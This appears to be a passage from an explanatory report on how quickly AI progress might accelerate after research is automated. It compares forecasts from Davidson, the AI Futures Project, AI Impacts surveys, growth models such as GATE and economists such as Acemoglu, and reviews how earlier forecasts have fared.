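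AI could accelerate this way even without automated research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI raises revenue, the revenue buys more chips for training, and the chips produce better AI. Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on chips. If doubling its chips doubles its revenue, its stock of chips keeps growing at the same rate, but if revenue rises 2.5-fold, that growth rate increases by 25%. Cunningham and colleagues think such effects already occur inside AI companies, but they expect the loops through the wider economy to be slower.

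AI progress might come in two bursts. Software could improve rapidly for a couple of years after AI takes over AI research, then slow down as chips for experiments run short. Electricity output might take four to six years to double, so the large new supply of chips that could start a second burst might arrive only after the first had faded. During the lull, AI could already be far above human level while factories and power stations were only beginning to multiply.

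### Telling the two orders apart

The clearest sign that research was changing first would be algorithms improving much faster than their recent rate of about threefold a year, while the number of human researchers and chips grew no faster than before and the rest of the economy hardly changed. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish that rate of improvement, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies could publish all of this without revealing how their models work.

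If rich countries' economies grew 10% a year while AI companies still needed human researchers to make progress, that would be strong evidence that the wider economy changes before research is automated. Large job losses in routine office work before any acceleration in science would also be strong evidence of this. The way AI companies divide their chips could give an earlier hint about the order. If they moved most of their chips from paying customers to their own automated research, they would be risking a lot of revenue on the expectation that research will come first.

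Even good data may not settle whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off as AI does more of the research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds no consensus on the question and warns that people with different assumptions about how AI research works could read the same evidence differently. Suppose AI wrote all of a company's code and the company's models improved no faster than before. A sceptic would conclude that coding had never been the bottleneck, while someone who expected an intelligence explosion could reply that only a few human tasks were still holding progress back.

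## How long do forecasters expect the whole passage to take?

Almost nobody has forecast the whole passage from human-level AI to a transformed physical world. Most forecasters estimate one part of it, such as the time from automated AI research to superintelligence. They also choose different start and end points, so a forecast of one year and a forecast of ten years can both be right.

### Davidson's model of 2023

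The best-known early model covers the years just before human-level AI. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily do all of them. AI can "readily" do a task if firms could profitably hand it over within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they do, and if there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task now. The world's output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to workers, so doing a fifth of their work is worth about $10 trillion a year.

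Davidson measured progress in effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the software. He guessed that training AI to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do the first 20%, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, it grows 10,000-fold in eight years. This estimate rose to 12 years when he modeled human investment more carefully, and fell to five when he assumed that AI would do a growing share of the research. When he varied all the uncertain inputs, the median time was about three years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

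His own best guess, which allowed for things the model leaves out, was also three years. He gave a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He expected the next step, from AI that matches professionals at all cognitive tasks to superintelligence, to take less than a year. He argued that AI would speed up software research more than tenfold, and that software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year.

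These estimates are about what AI could do. Davidson expected actual use to spread more slowly, as long as AI does what people intend. He guessed AI would take about ten years to go from being used in 20% of the economy's tasks to more than 95%, because firms adapt slowly, workers resist and people hesitate to hand over decisions.

Newer models have largely replaced Davidson's. The AI Futures Project's model still uses the idea of effective compute but represents the automation of AI research in more detail, while Epoch AI's GATE focuses on investment and economic growth. Davidson now studies what happens after AI research is fully automated. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), he and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that better software would then produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that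 it would produce more than ten.

### From automated coders to superintelligence

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project divides the path to superintelligence into milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. A later milestone is AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher standard than human-level AI.

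*AI 2027*, the scenario that the group published in April 2025, has an automated coder arriving in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence by the end of the year. In the scenario, superintelligence therefore comes about nine months after the automated coder.

The group used to date the first milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what length of task an AI must complete before it can replace a company's engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds engineers up. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that zero means no help, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the remainder of 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work five times as fast after 18 months.

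In November 2026, the group moved its dates earlier because of new evidence from inside Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI progress was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. They calculate that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

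All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

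Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report as proprietary, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to Mother Jones. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

Even if METR's estimate is right, it doesn't establish how long the later stages will take. If progress stays twice as fast, progress that would have taken ten years will take five. For the later stages to take only months, as in *AI 2027*, progress has to keep accelerating.

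### What the surveys ask

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its newest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. The survey asks about two milestones. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

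The researchers expect the two milestones to come decades apart, even though the milestones sound almost the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the dates for 2023 and the earlier date for all occupations. The other dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
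|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is shrinking, but it was still 56 years in the latest survey. AI Impacts' definition for the question about occupations requires only that such machines could be built, although Sarma and colleagues write that the question also requires economic deployment. The gap therefore doesn't measure how long society needs to put capable machines to work. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

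The wording probably explains part of the gap. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post, points out that only the question about tasks tells researchers to assume science continues without major disruption. Researchers also estimate dates for several particular jobs before they answer the question about all occupations, which may bring difficult cases to mind. AI Impacts doesn't know which explanation is right.

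Researchers in the 2016 survey were also asked what would happen after machines can do every task. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years, and an 80% chance within 30. When asked about this interval directly, then, researchers expected it to be far shorter than 56 years, though their range was very wide.

The 2024 sample has weaknesses too. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less, which may matter for questions about speed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies. The company researchers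 see unpublished systems, but they also have a stronger incentive to believe in them.

Other surveys include people outside AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had come closest to the survey's "rapid" scenario. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability and corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on its forum post *Introducing LEAP*. The two can differ greatly, because an expert who is certain that 23 out of 100 panellists will choose the scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all 100 will and otherwise none.

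In a pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters addressed speed more directly by estimating the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median estimate of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 8%. Six years of progress in two would be a threefold acceleration, which is the top of METR's range for Anthropic in late 2026. But METR measured one company at one time, while the forecasts cover two whole years.

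### Forecasts of economic growth

Economic forecasts usually give a growth rate for some future year without saying how long after human-level AI it comes. Erdil and Besiroglu thought in 2023 that the odds of AI bringing growth above 30% a year by 2100 were about even. Their simplest model has no new technology at all. AI workers and machines multiply because people invest in them, and growth passes 30% if

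*c* ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *c* is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work and *s* is the share of output that the economy saves. At their estimate of $15,000 per AI worker, the economy has to save about 20%, which many countries already do.

| Cost per AI worker | Share of output the economy must save |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $30,000 | 32% |
| $60,000 | 53% |
| $150,000 | 100% |

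The $15,000 covers only chips and electricity. An AI worker that lifts things would also need a robot body, so the cost for the whole economy would be higher. The formula also leaves out wear, which matters for chips that last only a few years.

Both came to expect a long wait for AI that can do this. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, they put full automation at 2045 or later and argued that an explosion driven by AI research alone was implausible. But they still expected the economy to double every year or two once AI had taken over most work.

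Economists who forecast small effects often have much weaker AI in mind. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimates that AI will profitably take over or assist with about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut the cost of each by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. Even if AI affected ten times as many tasks, the gain would be only 6.6%, because each task would still become just 14% cheaper.

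Human-level AI would affect both numbers. Companies could also use the extra output to build more AI workers, a possibility Acemoglu's calculation leaves out. His forecast may be right about the AI of the 2020s and still be of little use for predicting the years after human-level AI. Jones and Tonetti's slower forecast has the same limitation.

### The forecasts side by side

Where a forecaster gave only a date or a growth rate, the table leaves it in that form.

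| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Technological progress is dramatically faster | 20% within 2 years, 80% within 30 | Survey |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | Median of 3 years, 80% within 10 | Model and judgement |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Under 1 year | Model and judgement |
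| Davidson, 2023 | People use AI in 20% of tasks | People use AI in over 95% | About 10 years | Judgement |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | No event | Growth above 30% a year | About even odds by 2100 | Review of arguments |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 2024 | Ten years later | 0.66% higher productivity | Calculation from task data |
| Amodei, 2024 | Powerful AI | 50 to 100 years' progress in biology | 5 to 10 years | Judgement |
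| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | About 9 months | Scenario |
| GATE, 2025 | No event | Growth of 23% a year | In 2027 | Economic model |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI does all AI research | More than 3 years' worth of AI progress | 60% within 1 year | Model and judgement |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | AI matters more than people in AI research | AI beats top experts at all remote work | Median of 1.75 years if the start comes before 2035 | Judgement |
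| Binder, 2026 | Robots can do all industrial work | American utilities double their output | 4 to 5 years | Model of 71 industries |
| Jones and Tonetti, 2026 | Today | 2075 | Growth of 2.5% a year | Economic model, slower version |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | No event | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Model and judgement |

The central estimates of less than two years are all for the time to reach better AI. Those for the time to reach new medicine, more electricity or widespread use range from 4 to 10 years. We would expect this if software can improve on existing chips while hospitals and power stations take longer.

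The rows can't be added to get a total time, because some of the periods could overlap. Biologists could use powerful AI while builders put up power stations, for example. Even when one stage follows another, the median time for both together is usually not the sum of the two medians.

### Where the disagreements come from

Some of the disagreement comes from how surveys word their questions. Sarma and colleagues say researchers' answers about the same milestone can differ by 10 to 15 years depending on the wording. But they add that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and see the same data, often still reach very different conclusions.

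Whether a definition includes robots can greatly affect a forecast. The forecasting website Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI, which can pass its tests on a computer, and another about a stronger system that must also be able to assemble a complicated model car. Binder's estimate starts from a robot that can do industrial work, while the period Davidson estimates can end before such a robot exists. A forecaster who starts from human-level AI may therefore have to add the time until capable robots exist to Binder's estimate.

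Forecasters also disagree about how easily AI can replace scarce inputs and how long people will take to adopt it. In the earlier example based on GATE, AI took over 30% of tasks within five years, with an elasticity of 0.6. The table adds slower automation and Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, and shows the extra annual growth in each case.

| Elasticity between tasks | Change takes 5 years | Change takes 20 years |
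|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 4.6% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 2.6% |

In this example, slow adoption reduces growth more than a low elasticity does. Growth is more than twice as fast with an elasticity of 0.3 and adoption within five years as with an elasticity of 0.6 and adoption over 20 years. An economist who expects adoption to take decades can therefore accept GATE's assumptions about how tasks fit together and still forecast modest growth. For a robot industry that builds more of itself, though, a late start would delay growth without necessarily slowing it.

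Some forecasts exclude deliberate delay. The AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman researcher assumes that nobody substantially slows down, and Binder assumes that people want to build as fast as they reasonably can. Mowshowitz points out that action by companies or governments would make the wait longer. These forecasts can still be useful estimates of how fast things could go, but a government deciding whether to intervene can't treat them as predictions of what will happen.

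### How earlier forecasts have fared

Most forecasts have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd by his own account. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd finds that someone who expected their six-month predictions to take 6 to 18 months to come true would have done well.

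For example, in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction at first. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on a well-known test of software repair by mid-2025, but the best published scores that August were about 75%. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that real events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the automated coder would arrive about 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, in early 2028 rather than March 2027.

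By November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up research by an amount the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. The earlier grade summarizes how a range of predictions had fared, while this one depends on METR's estimate for one company, which could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

The group's dates have quickly become earlier. In the roughly three months between its original model and the April update, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that Kokotajlo changed his judgement of what an automated coder must be able to do. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take three years with 80% reliability, but he lowered this to one year because a new Claude model impressed him. With time horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings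 the date forward by about six months.

Forecasts of economic effects have a shorter record, but so far the fastest growth model has done much worse than the fastest forecasts of AI's abilities, which were nearly right. GATE's figure of 23% growth in 2027 looks far too high, since the world economy was still growing at about 3% a year in 2026. The gap between what AI can do and what it changes has therefore been wider than the fast forecasters expected. But all of this evidence comes from AI that still needed people to check its work, and nobody can yet test forecasts of how long change will take after AI reaches human level.
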